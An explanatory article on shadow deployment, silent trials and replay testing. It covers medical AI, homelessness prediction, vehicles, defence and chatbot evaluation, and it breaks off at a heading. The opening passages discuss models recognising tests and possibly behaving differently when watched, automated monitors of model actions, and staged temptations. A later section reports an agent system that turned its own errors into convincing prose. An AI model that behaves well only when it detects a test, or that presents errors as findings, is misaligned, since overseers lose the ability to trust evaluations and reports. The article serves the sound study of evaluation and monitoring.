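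A strategic model will find it harder to disguise its behaviour in actual use than in tests, provided that someone checks it. While Anthropic's staff were trying out early versions of Sonnet 4.5, an automated monitor checked about 10% of the model's actions in the company's coding tool and found no more concerning behaviour than in earlier models. This is evidence against a large gap between how the model behaves in tests and in use. It is weaker evidence of how the model behaves when given a rare temptation, such as a chance to cover up a crime, because ordinary programming seldom presents one.

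### More realistic tests

Developers can try to reduce test awareness by making tests look more like real use. Anthropic added a filter that rejected needlessly implausible messages from its automated auditor. The filter lowered Sonnet 4.5's awareness score by only about a fifth.

Even a perfectly realistic test would not bring the score to zero. Donnelly and colleagues' model added its sign to 14.8% of replies to prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, some of which contain users' own attempts to test or trick the system. A more sensible target is the rate found in ordinary use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model commented on being tested in safety evaluations and in deployment traffic. The rates were similar except in evaluations of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules, where the model sometimes remarked,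 correctly, that the user was attempting one. The report adds that the absence of such remarks is not evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

Shadow deployment and replay are harder for a model to recognise as tests because their inputs come from real use. OpenAI has checked how much this helps by comparing real, replayed and constructed conversations. With these methods, a model that only reads a patient's file and returns a flag may receive no sign that it is being tested.

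An agent that uses tools can notice much more. Suppose a company runs an email agent in shadow. The agent sends a reply, then finds the outbox empty because no message may leave the system. In a replay of last March's work, the calendar may show today's date while every email discusses a deadline in the spring. If the agent opens a file that the original system never opened, the recording has no contents to return. The operators can simulate the missing parts, but then some of the inputs are invented again, and the agent may spot mistakes in them. Needham and colleagues also found that tests were easiest to recognise when they involved agents' work.

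Some situations, such as an email agent finding evidence of its own misconduct, will hardly ever come up in real inputs, so testers have to stage them. The more dramatic the staged situation is, the less it resembles ordinary email.

Developers can partly address this by suppressing the model's recognition of the test and running the test again. If misbehaviour stays at zero, as it did for Sonnet 4.5 on financial crimes, they have some evidence that the model's good behaviour did not depend on noticing the test. If misbehaviour rises, the cause is uncertain because of the overlap Feng and colleagues found between recognition and refusal. They suggest suppressing only the part of the signal that does not drive refusal, but they have shown this to work only partially and in one model.

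Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned tests too often for the evaluations to be reliable.

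## Silent trials of medical AI in hospitals

The greater risk with a model that analyses ultrasound images or blood results is that live data differ from the records its developers used, since the model is unlikely to detect that it is being tested. Researchers in Toronto, Stanford, London and Boston have each published a silent trial in which a model did worse on current patients than on past ones, and the Toronto model did no better than chance on current patients.

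### How a hospital runs a silent trial

The team first connects the model to live records. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes how Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, does this. Its researchers train models on a data warehouse, a copy of the hospital's records that has gone through several rounds of processing. The live database holds the same information in a different form, so the team has to write a translation for every item the model uses. A mistake in a translation can give the model a wrong or missing value without producing an error message.

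The team then decides what triggers the model, which also determines which patients it runs on. At Stanford, a model can run when a clinician does something, such as ordering a blood test, or at fixed intervals, such as every 15 minutes for all patients on a ward. If the developers' original test excluded patients who later moved to another hospital, the live model can't do the same, because nobody yet knows which patients will move. Corbin and colleagues note that a silent trial can expose this kind of mistake.

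Each time the model runs, the system saves the output with the patient's identifier, the time and the inputs, but doesn't show the output to clinicians. A second program later looks up what happened to the patient. For a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, this program would take the discharge date from the log and check a month later whether the patient had been readmitted.

Most models produce a probability, so before the trial the team should also set the threshold above which that probability counts as a warning. If the team chose the threshold after seeing the outcomes, it could pick one that happened to suit those patients, and would then overestimate how well the model will do on future patients. Testing the model at a fixed threshold can also show that it flags far too many patients, which the AUROC can hide because it measures only how well the model ranks them.

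The last step is deciding whether to proceed. Corbin and colleagues recommend basing this decision on the live results rather than the results on past data. The hospital would benefit from writing down its minimum requirements in advance, such as catching 90% of cases with no more than ten false alarms a day. Otherwise, people who have spent two years on a model may find reasons to accept less.

### The Toronto kidney model

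The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto developed a model to predict from an early ultrasound whether an infant with hydronephrosis would need surgery. Hydronephrosis is a swelling of one or both kidneys that occurs when urine does not drain properly, and some cases clear up on their own. Doctors usually repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years to find out which children need surgery, and may add tests that involve catheters and radioactive tracers. The developers wanted fewer children to go through these other tests.

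*The silent trial* reports that the developers had 1,643 kidney examinations from 294 patients and tested the model on a random fifth of them. The AUROC was 0.90. The developers chose a threshold intended to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, because missing one would be especially harmful.

From August to December 2020, clinicians treated patients as usual while a separate research team ran the model on the ultrasound images from each visit. The researchers later recorded which children had surgery. On these 523 examinations, the AUROC was 0.50. The model flagged every kidney, including the 387 that were not obstructed. The AUROC's margin of error rounded to 0.00, which suggests that the model gave almost every kidney the same score.

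Clinicians and engineers came up with three possible explanations. The new patients were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks instead of 61. The right kidney accounted for 42% of the obstructed kidneys, up from 36%. The images also looked different, even after they were cropped and adjusted in the same way. The researchers tested these explanations by changing the model or the images and running the model again on the same patients.

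| | AUROC | Obstructed kidneys caught | Other kidneys correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Past data** | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| **First silent trial, original model** | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| **Age and side of the body added** | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| **Images also saved as JPEG files** | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| **Retrained model, second silent trial** | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

The AUROC had fallen because the file format changed. The original images were JPEGs, which discard some detail to save space, and the new ones were PNGs, which keep it. Putting the new images through the original processing steps had not helped. But when the researchers also saved the processed images as JPEGs and reloaded them, the AUROC rose to 0.85, or 0.84 without the information on age and side. The two medical explanations, though probably more convincing to a doctor, accounted for almost none of the fall.

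The researchers had found this repair by trying changes on the same patients, so they needed a fresh test. They retrained the model on the combined old and new data and ran a second silent trial on 711 examinations from 202 patients, in which the AUROC was 0.91.

The model still raised many false alarms. The second trial included 75 examinations of obstructed kidneys and 636 of unobstructed kidneys. At the chosen threshold, the model missed about two of the 75 and wrongly flagged about 293 of the 636, so only one flag in five was correct. It was more useful for ruling out surgery, since about 343 of the 345 examinations it cleared were of unobstructed kidneys.

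The researchers also compared results by sex, side of the swelling, ultrasound machine and postal code. They report that the model caught more than 90% of obstructed kidneys in every group, but some groups were tiny. Only six of the 75 obstructed kidneys were in girls. The model caught all six, but even a model that missed 39% of obstructed kidneys in girls would do that 5% of the time. They also report that the model cleared more than half of the unobstructed kidneys in every group, although their table gives 48% for children with swelling on the left side.

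The reference standard was also imperfect, because a kidney counted as obstructed if the child had surgery, and the decision to operate can depend on the surgeon and the family. Many children had several examinations, which the researchers treated as independent, so the results are less certain than they would be with 711 separate cases.

### Smaller losses elsewhere

Clinicians in Toronto would soon have noticed a model that flagged every child, but a performance loss of a few points, like the one Corbin and colleagues found at Stanford, is harder to notice in ordinary use. They ran 12 models silently from 11 January to 15 February 2023. Whenever a clinician ordered certain blood tests, the models predicted whether each result would be abnormal. The models were meant to discourage tests whose results doctors could have guessed.

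All 12 models had a lower AUROC on live data than on past data, by about 0.05 on average. The sodium model's AUROC fell the most, from 0.79 to 0.71, and the calcium model's fell the least, from 0.80 to 0.79, which is within the margin of error. Corbin and colleagues suggest three possible causes. Patients and medical practice may have changed since the training data ended in 2021. The translations between the two databases may have been imperfect. Some data that appeared to be available in the warehouse may not have been accessible when the models ran. They do not measure how much each cause contributed, but the models did better on patients with more data available, so missing data probably contributed.

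These are results from 2020 and 2023, and both involved models built for one narrow prediction. More recent trials in London and Boston had similar losses, including one that used a large language model. Both report their results as F1 scores, which combine two other measures. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, and recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the model catches. The formula is

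F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clinical notes describe a side effect, and a system flags 100 notes, of which 76 are correct. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.76. A system that caught all 100 side effects but raised 64 false alarms would also score 0.76, as would one that raised no false alarms but missed 39 of the 100. A hospital would regard these as three very different systems, so it needs to see precision and recall as well as F1.

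*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital. The model used information from a child's first day in hospital to predict whether the child would stay for more than three days. Its accuracy was 88% on 302 past patients and about 78% on the 1,052 live admissions between January and June 2024. The average F1 score for short and long stays fell from 0.85 to 0.76.

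The researchers call the live results consistent with the earlier ones, but the share of wrong predictions nearly doubled, from 12% to 22%. The model got worse at recognising both long stays (82% identified, down from 91%) and short ones (70%, down from 79%), so a different mix of patients does not explain the change. One possible cause is that staff entered some diagnosis codes after the first day, which would have given the model information in the original test that it lacked in live use. The researchers had assumed that the codes in the old records were available on the first day, since most children arrive with a referral.

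*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen et al., 2026) reports a test in Boston of a system that looks for side effects of cancer immunotherapy in doctors' and nurses' notes. Up to 40% of patients on the drugs concerned have such effects, which can include inflammation of the heart or lungs. The system is agentic in that it divides the work among several calls to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini. Some calls detect side effects, and others grade their severity or assess whether the notes attribute them to the drug. For detection and grading, the system runs the model three times and uses another call to resolve any disagreement.

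On 263 past notes, the system's F1 for detecting current side effects was 0.92. This is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising that a side effect is present and one for recognising that it is absent. From May to July 2025, the system processed 884 new notes silently, and its overall F1 was 0.76. This score pools detection with judgments about the cause and how certain it is. Gallifant and colleagues think that newer note templates and a wider range of patients probably caused the fall, but they calculated the two scores differently.

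Including the F1 for absence in the average can raise the score considerably when most notes contain no side effect. In the example of 1,000 notes, the F1 for absence would be 0.97, and averaging it with the 0.76 for presence gives 0.87 for the same predictions. Part of the fall in Boston may therefore come from how the score was calculated. Even so, the system's severity grades fully matched the human reviewer's in only 62% of the live notes.

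### From hidden output to real use

Hospitals run silent trials to predict how a model will perform once clinicians can see its output. To check these predictions, researchers would have to compare the model's silent results with its results after activation. Ideally, they would keep the output hidden for a random group of patients after activation, because treatment that prevents a predicted event would otherwise make the model look worse. Stanford's system can randomise patients this way, but the papers from Toronto, Stanford, London and Boston do not report such a comparison.

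In a later phase of the Boston study, research staff saw the system's output, but the clinicians treating the patients did not. Sixteen research coordinators and one research nurse each reviewed 20 old notes, some with the system's help and some without. With help, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and the share of notes on which a reviewer graded all six side effects correctly rose from 19% to 26%.

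The reviewers also agreed with one another far more often. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on severity rose from 0.22 to 0.85 for one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 for the other. Agreement rose much more than accuracy did, as would happen if reviewers were copying the system's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Gallifant and colleagues warn of this possibility and say they did not design the study to test for it. If the system led every reviewer to make the same mistakes, drug safety records could be worse than if reviewers made different ones, because a second reviewer would no longer catch the first one's errors.

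After its silent trial, London ran a small pilot in intensive care, mainly to test a different function, which found past patients similar to a new one. Clinicians rated its usefulness for 25 patients at an average of 4.2 out of 10 on the day of admission and 4.4 two weeks later. The researchers argue that a middling score is best, since a very high one would mean that the tool only gave clinicians information they already had. This interpretation is odd, because clinicians who learned nothing new would have little reason to rate the tool as very useful.

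*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development and counted silent trials as a separate kind of evidence. It found that direct evidence from live use was limited, came mostly from high-income settings and was concentrated in radiology.

### What published trials measure

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature Health*, is the broadest survey of the method so far. The reviewers searched three databases for work published from 2015 to 2025 and identified 891 articles, 75 of which met their criteria.

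The studies overwhelmingly reported technical measures such as the AUROC, precision and recall. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was wrong with the patients in that hospital, and these checks varied widely in thoroughness. The reviewers also found relatively little about how staff would use the model or whether anyone had consulted the people it would affect. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials concentrated on measures with no clinical use and others did the bare minimum.

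The Toronto researchers timed people using their program and found that untrained users could produce a prediction in less than a minute. They also surveyed families after clinic visits. Of the 44 who replied, 77% said that knowing whether their child would need surgery, which is what the model predicts, mattered most to them. About two-thirds supported the use of AI in their care. The others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt that they knew too little about it.

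### The case for making silent trials standard

Tikhomirov's co-author Melissa McCradden leads Project CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, which is writing guidance for silent trials. She told Adelaide University that the group would like silent trials to be mandatory when AI tools are adopted in medicine. She also co-wrote the Toronto study, in which a silent trial revealed a serious failure.

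McCradden and colleagues mainly argue that a model's performance depends on where it is used. They describe a major gap in local evidence about whether AI products work, are safe and treat patients fairly. A regulator or vendor can test a model thoroughly at ten hospitals and still not learn that the eleventh saves its images in another format. A silent trial at that hospital can reveal the problem before it affects a patient.

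Hospitals widely adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The silent trial* cites a later outside evaluation, published in 2021, which found that the model was poor at separating patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not, and that its predicted risks did not match how often sepsis occurred. A hospital could have found this out by running the model silently on its own patients before its staff relied on the warnings.

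### Cost, delay and consent

Computing is a small part of the cost of a silent trial. Stanford spent less than $300 on cloud services for its five-week trial of 12 models, and the Boston system cost about two cents per note, or less than $20 for the whole silent phase. Stanford also needed data scientists, engineers, security staff and specialists in its records software. In Boston, people had to read the notes to establish the right answers. Each note required 36 assessments, or 31,824 in total.

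A large teaching hospital may already employ people with these skills, but a small one may not. A small hospital would also need longer to see enough cases. At ten obstructed kidneys a year, it would take seven and a half years to match the 75 in Toronto's second trial. A strict rule could keep useful tools out of small hospitals. But these hospitals may need a local test most, because developers often train models on records from large centres. A reasonable rule might let small hospitals with similar patients and equipment pool their results, as long as each still checks its own data connection.

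A silent trial also delays any benefit. If a model would save one life a month, six people it would have saved die during a six-month trial. But the hospital can't know whether the model works without testing it, and the original Toronto model would have flagged every child and saved nobody. The delay can be short. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* (Shamout, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes how NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, silently ran a preliminary version of the paper's X-ray model during the first wave of the pandemic, and reports that it made accurate predictions in real time. Hospitals could avoid unnecessary delay by ending a trial after a set number of relevant cases instead of a set number of months.

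Hospitals usually do not ask patients for consent to a silent trial. The London study did not need individual consent because it used anonymised records the hospital already collected. In Boston, the ethics boards waived consent for research on patients' notes because the risk was minimal and care did not change. The research staff in the later phase gave consent because their own behaviour was being studied.

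The argument for this practice is strong where the data stay inside the hospital and nobody acts on the output. Asking every patient for consent would also make the results less representative if those who refused differed from those who agreed. But patients may object for reasons unrelated to their treatment, for example if a company will profit from a product that the hospital tested on their records. Telling patients about the trial and letting them opt out would respect these objections with little drawback. It is unclear from the Toronto survey how many would opt out, because its questions were about using AI in care, not about silent trials.

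### When a hidden alert is right

The hardest objection to silent trials concerns patients whom the model could have helped. Suppose the model correctly flags a patient for sepsis at two in the morning, but the ward staff can't see the warning and haven't noticed anything wrong. By eight, six hours after the warning, the patient is in intensive care.

The hospital can reply that nobody knew at two o'clock whether the warning was correct. In Toronto's first trial, the model flagged all 136 obstructed kidneys, but it also flagged every other kidney, so its flags were worthless. Even after the repair, four in five flags were wrong. Doctors who acted on all of them might have put many healthy children through tests with catheters and radioactive tracers.

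The hospital might also argue, less convincingly, that the patient received the same care as they would have without the trial. But a hospital that chooses not to look at a warning is in a different position from one that never had it. If a doctor tried an unproven blood test on a patient and got an alarming result, we would expect her at least to consider how likely it was to be right, not ignore it because other patients never had the test.

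The justification for hiding a model's warnings depends on real doubt about the model, and it weakens as evidence reduces that doubt. If nine out of ten warnings were correct over the first three months, the hospital would have little justification for hiding them for another three. It should schedule interim reviews by people who are not treating the patients, as in drug trials, and decide beforehand what result would end the silent phase.

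The harm to a patient from hiding a prediction also depends on whether it contains information that staff lack. At Stanford, the laboratory result arrived soon after the hidden prediction, so hiding it withheld almost nothing. The Boston system mostly found side effects that a clinician had already written down. A chest X-ray model, however, may find a possible tumour that the radiologist missed. Someone who reads the log a week later can usually still call the patient back in time, and the hospital should make sure that someone does.

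Sepsis is too urgent for a later review, so the hospital has to decide before the trial whether anyone will watch the output live and when that person may intervene. If that person passed on every convincing warning, the trial would become an unplanned release of an untested model. Under a narrower rule, an independent clinician would open the patient's record after a very high score and call the ward only if, in her own medical judgment, the record showed that the patient needed urgent help. The team would have to analyse these patients separately, because their outcomes would no longer show what happens without the model.

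## Shadow deployment in public services, vehicles, defence and software

A public agency that runs a model in shadow can also leave correct warnings unused, sometimes for months. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, took this risk with a model that predicts which tenants are likely to become homeless. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the project, in which researchers worked with the county's Department of Human Services to distribute rental assistance more effectively.

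### Finding tenants at risk of homelessness

Under the county's existing process, tenants have to seek help themselves. The researchers wanted the county to approach people at high risk before they lost their homes. They ran their models in shadow to test them on new data. This reduces the risk of leakage, which means giving a model information that nobody had at the time of the prediction.

The researchers report that their models are ten times better than random selection at identifying people who will need homelessness services. If a shadow run listed 100 tenants and 22 later used the services, a random list of the same length would include only about two such people. But with only 100 tenants, the model's long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 31%. The models also identified only 28% of the people whom the existing process overlooked and who became homeless.

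The researchers describe their models as fair and equitable, but only a large shadow run could confirm this. In the example of 100 people, an ethnic group with 20 members would include only four or five service users at the average rate, so one or two more or fewer would change that group's result considerably.

Records of homelessness services can also miss homeless people, such as those who sleep on a friend's sofa or leave the county. Baumann gives an example from American healthcare of how much the choice of outcome can matter. A widely used algorithm for finding patients with high needs favoured white patients over Black patients because it used the cost of their care as a measure of need. A shadow run that compared predicted with actual costs would not have revealed this bias.

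Agencies that use algorithms to take money from people have even more reason to test those algorithms in shadow first. Baumann cites Australia's "robodebt" system, which miscalculated social security overpayments and pursued people for the money. If caseworkers had checked a random sample of the debts before the government sent any demands, they could have found the errors without harming anyone.

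### Why the researchers still planned a trial

A shadow run can show whether the model finds people who will need homelessness services, but not whether paying their rent would keep them in their homes. Some may need treatment for an addiction, or have to leave a violent partner. Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard website about local government, reports that people who work on eviction prevention similarly warn that preventing evictions is not the same as preventing homelessness.

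The researchers therefore planned a randomised trial to compare their approach with the existing process and test whether rental assistance prevents homelessness among the people the model selects. If 22% would otherwise use homelessness services, as in the example, and assistance halved that share, a trial would need about 180 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A county that cannot afford to help everyone can also defend choosing recipients by lottery more easily than a court could defend releasing defendants at random.

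There is already good evidence that money can help prevent homelessness. *Do homelessness prevention programs prevent homelessness?* (Phillips and Sullivan, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which people at imminent risk of homelessness were eligible for temporary assistance averaging nearly $2,000. The offer lowered homelessness by 3.8 percentage points, from a base rate of 4.1%. A programme therefore has to help about 26 people to keep one from becoming homeless, which costs around $50,000.

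Better targeting could make preventing homelessness much cheaper. Assume again that 22% of the people on Allegheny's list would otherwise become homeless. If assistance lowered their risk by the same proportion as in the trial, the county could prevent one case by helping about five people, at a total cost of just under $10,000. If it instead lowered their risk by the same 3.8 percentage points, each case prevented would still cost around $50,000, despite the better predictions. These figures are rough, because the 22% is an assumption and the county's tenants may differ from the people in the trial. A shadow run can't show which estimate is closer to the truth, because it doesn't change who receives assistance.

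A similar programme in California has gone further, using a predictive model since 2021 to contact people at high risk of homelessness and connect them to services. California Policy Lab's *HPU Early Outcomes Report* (2025) finds that enrolment in the pilot was associated with less homelessness and more stable housing. The report still calls for rigorous evaluation through a randomised trial, which should end in 2027. In a comparison without randomisation, people who answer the phone and accept help may already have better prospects than those who don't.

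### Tesla's shadow mode

Tesla calls its version of the technique "shadow mode". According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon may take a page out of Tesla’s playbook*, new driving software runs in the background of a car without controlling it, and developers use the data to see how it would have performed in control. The article repeats the claim that developers can measure safety and effectiveness this way, but gives no results.

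Engineers can compare the background software's choices with those of a human driver or the software already driving the car. Either can be wrong, so when the two disagree, engineers have to judge by what happened next.

A car's cameras produce far more video than a manufacturer can review, so any system of this kind needs rules for what to upload. Saving the few seconds around each disagreement between the driver and the software would provide useful training examples, but would miss every case where both made the same mistake. To measure safety, a manufacturer would also have to upload a random sample of ordinary driving and record the total distance. The distance is needed to calculate the rate of disagreement, which is 1,000 times higher for a thousand disagreements in 10,000 miles than for a thousand in 10 million.

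Shadow mode works best for checking predictions about other road users. If the software predicts that the car in the next lane will pull in front, the next few seconds show whether it was right, and the prediction did not influence the other driver. Shadow mode is a much weaker test of the software's own driving, because a person keeps correcting the car's position, so small steering errors never build up.

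Even with a large fleet, shadow mode can't directly measure how often driving software would crash. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its software causes fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the software would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Millions of cars could cover that distance in shadow mode within days, but the software would not have driven any of those miles. Engineers would have to use the logs or a simulator to estimate which disagreements between the software and the driver would have ended in a crash, and the result would depend on how accurate those estimates were.

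### The Pentagon's interest

In a speech reported by DefenseScoop, Jaret Riddick, then the US Defense Department's principal director for autonomy, cited Tesla's method as a model for the armed forces. He led a project called Operational Trust in Mission Autonomy, which aimed to give engineers a way to measure trust in autonomous systems. He acknowledged that many people, particularly neuroscientists, had told him this was impossible. The department said its work was in an "exploration phase", and DefenseScoop's article mentions no shadow trials.

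Riddick also imagined separate AI systems that would control whether an autonomous vehicle behaved as intended. This is closer to runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a system in use and can hand control to a simpler backup. It would not be shadow deployment, because the second system could change what the vehicle did. A Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems (2025) lists runtime assurance among its test methods, along with continuous and adversarial testing.

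Shadow deployment is difficult for armed forces because peacetime operations provide few of the inputs they most need to test. A targeting system can run in shadow mode through a year of exercises without encountering an enemy trying to fool it. Retired general Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, warns in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that adversaries will try to counter American systems. Red-teaming can imitate such attempts, although the testers have to guess what the enemy will do.

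Shanahan also expects AI updates to arrive within hours or days during a war, instead of the months or years they used to take. A 60-day shadow run would be little use for a model that changes every day. He suggests training some people in combat units to test AI themselves, perhaps with a uniform patch to show they are qualified.

The armed forces had little formal guidance on testing AI until recently. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the Air Force relied largely on "ad hoc and bespoke" processes. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) now sets out methods for government test teams. It says traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small input changes can have large effects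 and partly because the systems change quickly. Testers therefore can't easily generalise from one set of results.

The guidebook recommends involving test teams from the start of development, writing testable requirements, and using mathematical proofs to supplement physical trials. It leaves problems specific to generative AI, such as chatbots, to later editions.

### Test pilots and unfamiliar manoeuvres

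DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed an AI program for dogfights that easily beat a human pilot in simulation, according to Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The agency then put it in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot on board who could switch it off. Wallin said many of the "novel behaviors" that had excited people in simulation were the reasons the pilots ended the tests, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

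The AI was flying the aircraft, so this was not a shadow deployment. It shows how people react when the system takes control, which a shadow run would have left out. The story is second-hand and gives no numbers, so we can't tell how often the pilots intervened or whether they were right to. A manoeuvre nobody had seen before might have been dangerous, or safe but alarming to someone in the cockpit.

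Each intervention also removed the evidence that would have settled the question, because nobody could see how the AI's manoeuvre would have ended once the pilot had taken over. Counting every intervention as an AI failure would have assumed that the pilots' judgment was always correct, and ignoring the interrupted manoeuvres would have left out the most worrying ones.

Wallin, who wrote CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report on military AI testing, says one of its main recommendations is to involve operators much earlier. A shadow run could help by recording the manoeuvres an AI program would have made while a human flew, so that pilots could watch them in a simulator after landing. They could then object to the unsafe ones and get used to the rest before the program controlled a real aircraft, although a strange manoeuvre may worry them less in a simulator than in flight.

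### An automated observer in shadow mode

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) reports one of the few shadow trials of AI software in which the developer set the rules for judging the results in advance. Wu runs an AI agent system that writes digests and analyses of outside sources. The system sometimes turned its own technical errors into convincing prose. Once, it received an error page and wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis". People reading the output had found about 70% of the system's silent failures, which thousands of automated tests had mostly missed.

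Wu built an automated observer to look for this kind of error. Five simple rules check each document for signs such as error codes or repeated filler. If a rule finds one, a language model examines the document. The model must quote its evidence word for word, and the program discards any quotation that does not appear in the document.

In offline tests, the observer caught all six known failures and raised no false alarms on four good documents, but it missed all four examples of failures that Wu had not written a rule for. An observer also could not have detected 16 of the 24 past incidents that Wu had labelled, because they left no trace in the text.

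In shadow mode, the observer's warnings appeared in a separate part of a daily report and did not affect quality scores or alert anyone. On the first day, 29 June 2026, a star-rating field shared by about ten sources triggered the rule against repeated filler. The false alarm would have recurred every day, but Wu corrected the rule the same day, and the observer then ran for 26 days without a warning. The four good documents in the offline test were evidently not varied enough to reveal the problem.

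During those 26 days, a different check in the same daily job produced false accusations on 6 and 9 July. The count of clean days apparently left them out because it covered only the new rules. Even if we accept the count, the rule of three means that false alarms could occur on as many as one day in nine.

Before looking at the data, Wu wrote down three conditions for ending shadow mode, a practice researchers call pre-registration. Every recurring false alarm had to be fixed, the observer had to have either caught a real failure or stayed quiet, and quiet days had to cost almost nothing. The conditions were weak, because a disconnected observer that never gave a warning would have met all three.

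Before taking the program out of shadow mode, Wu found that the setting for doing so never reached it, so it would have stayed in shadow mode indefinitely. On the first day after the change, an audit found that the observer was adding its warnings too late to affect the quality scores, although according to the report they did. The shadow results had shown neither fault. A better test would have been to plant a known bad document in the live system and follow the warning to the person meant to receive it.

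The observer gave no warnings in the 12 days recorded after the change. Wu reports its precision as undefined rather than perfect, because there were no warnings to assess. The lack of warnings did not mean that the documents were free of errors. On 18 August, after the study had ended, Wu noticed two misleading labels on the reliability of sources that the observer had missed, and added a sixth rule.

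The study covers one system, and Wu and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, together built the observer, labelled the past failures and wrote the paper. The observer's days without false alarms are therefore weak evidence of how often another company's monitor would raise them. The first-day failure is more widely useful, because one case is enough to show that software can pass its offline tests and still go wrong as soon as it processes real documents.

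### What shadow running adds to a sandbox

Wu's trial can't show what share of faults a shadow run finds, because nobody knew how many faults there were. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, could count the faults because they planted them in software for a simulated robot arm that had to grasp, align and place objects. Some new versions were improvements, while others requested too much control, behaved more aggressively or made mistakes harder to recover from.

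Each new version first went through a sandbox, an isolated environment with controlled disturbances. It then ran in shadow beside the current version. The researchers report that 60% of the detections occurred in the sandbox and 40% in the shadow stage.

| Problem detected | Sandbox | Shadow stage |
|---|---|---|
| **Actions near or beyond the rules** | 24 | 17 |
| **Stalling until time ran out** | 18 | not given |
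| **Poor recovery from failure** | 6 | 0 |
| **Too many repeated attempts** | 0 | 8 |

These figures are averages per run of the experiment. The listed detections total 48 and 25, a split of 66% to 34%. The shadow stage also detected some stalls, and about seven of them would bring the split to the reported 60% to 40%.

The repeated attempts are the most informative result. The sandbox missed all of them, while the shadow stage detected them because the software had to handle the timing of a running system. A developer could reasonably expect other sandboxes to miss some timing faults too. The 40% figure is much less likely to apply elsewhere, because it depends on which faults the researchers planted. If the shadow stage had found twice as many cases of repeated attempts, with everything else unchanged, its share would have risen to 45%.

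The shadow stage was part of the simulation, so its "live" inputs came from a program and contained only the kinds of disturbance the researchers had thought to include. The star ratings that confused Wu's observer, by contrast, came from real sources. A shadow run on a physical robot might find more faults, such as those caused by worn motors or people walking past.

Qin and colleagues also estimated the effect of removing the shadow stage, working mainly from the logs of the full experiment instead of running a new one. The share of activated upgrades that led to unsafe behaviour rose from zero to 6.2%, while the arm's task success hardly changed. This suggests that a developer who looked only at task success would see little reason to keep the shadow stage.

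The full set of checks may have lowered the arm's success rate. By the last round of upgrades, the arm succeeded at 67.4% of its tasks with the full set of checks and 72.9% when every new version went straight into use, though this difference could be due to chance. When the software never changed, the rate was 65.5%. Without any checks, however, 60% of activations in the last round were unsafe, compared with none under the full process.

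Some upgrades that passed the checks failed later, when the researchers added sensor noise, delays or unfamiliar object positions. The system then tried to return to the previous version and succeeded about 80% of the time. Returning to an earlier version would be harder with a real robot, because a simulator can restore an earlier state instantly, while a real arm may be holding something and has to move to a safe position first.

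## Replaying past conversations with an unreleased model

Companies that run chatbots already have millions of realistic test inputs in the conversations people have had with their earlier models. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which replays these conversations with a new model to forecast how often it will misbehave. After release, OpenAI checks the forecasts against the model's actual behavior. Williams and colleagues describe the method and its tests in full, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) is a shorter account for general readers.

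### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 in January for help with a holiday budget and, in their third message, asked it to look up an exchange rate. To simulate the release of GPT-5.4, the researchers pick a random user message from recent conversations, in this case the third one. They keep the conversation through that message and discard GPT-5.2's answer and everything after it. GPT-5.4 then writes its own answer, in a setting meant to match ChatGPT as closely as possible.

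After repeating this for many conversations, the researchers use an automated audit to search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking. For each kind they want to measure, they then settle on instructions for an AI grader and count the answers it flags. If it flags 20 answers in 100,000 for harassment, they forecast the same rate after release. Once the model is in use, they apply the same grader and instructions to real conversations and compare the resulting rate with the forecast.

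Replaying past conversations differs from a silent trial in that the inputs may be weeks or months old, nobody answers alongside the model, and the forecast is checked against the model's own later behaviour. A perfect forecast therefore shows only that the developer knew beforehand how often the model would misbehave, not that the model behaves well.

The replay also stops after one answer, so it is an open-loop test. If GPT-5.4 quoted a wrong exchange rate, the user might object or book the holiday, but neither reaction would appear in the results. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but it did not meaningfully improve their estimates. However, their graders judged only the final answer in each conversation, so they would have had trouble detecting harm that builds up over several answers.

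### What the forecasts got right

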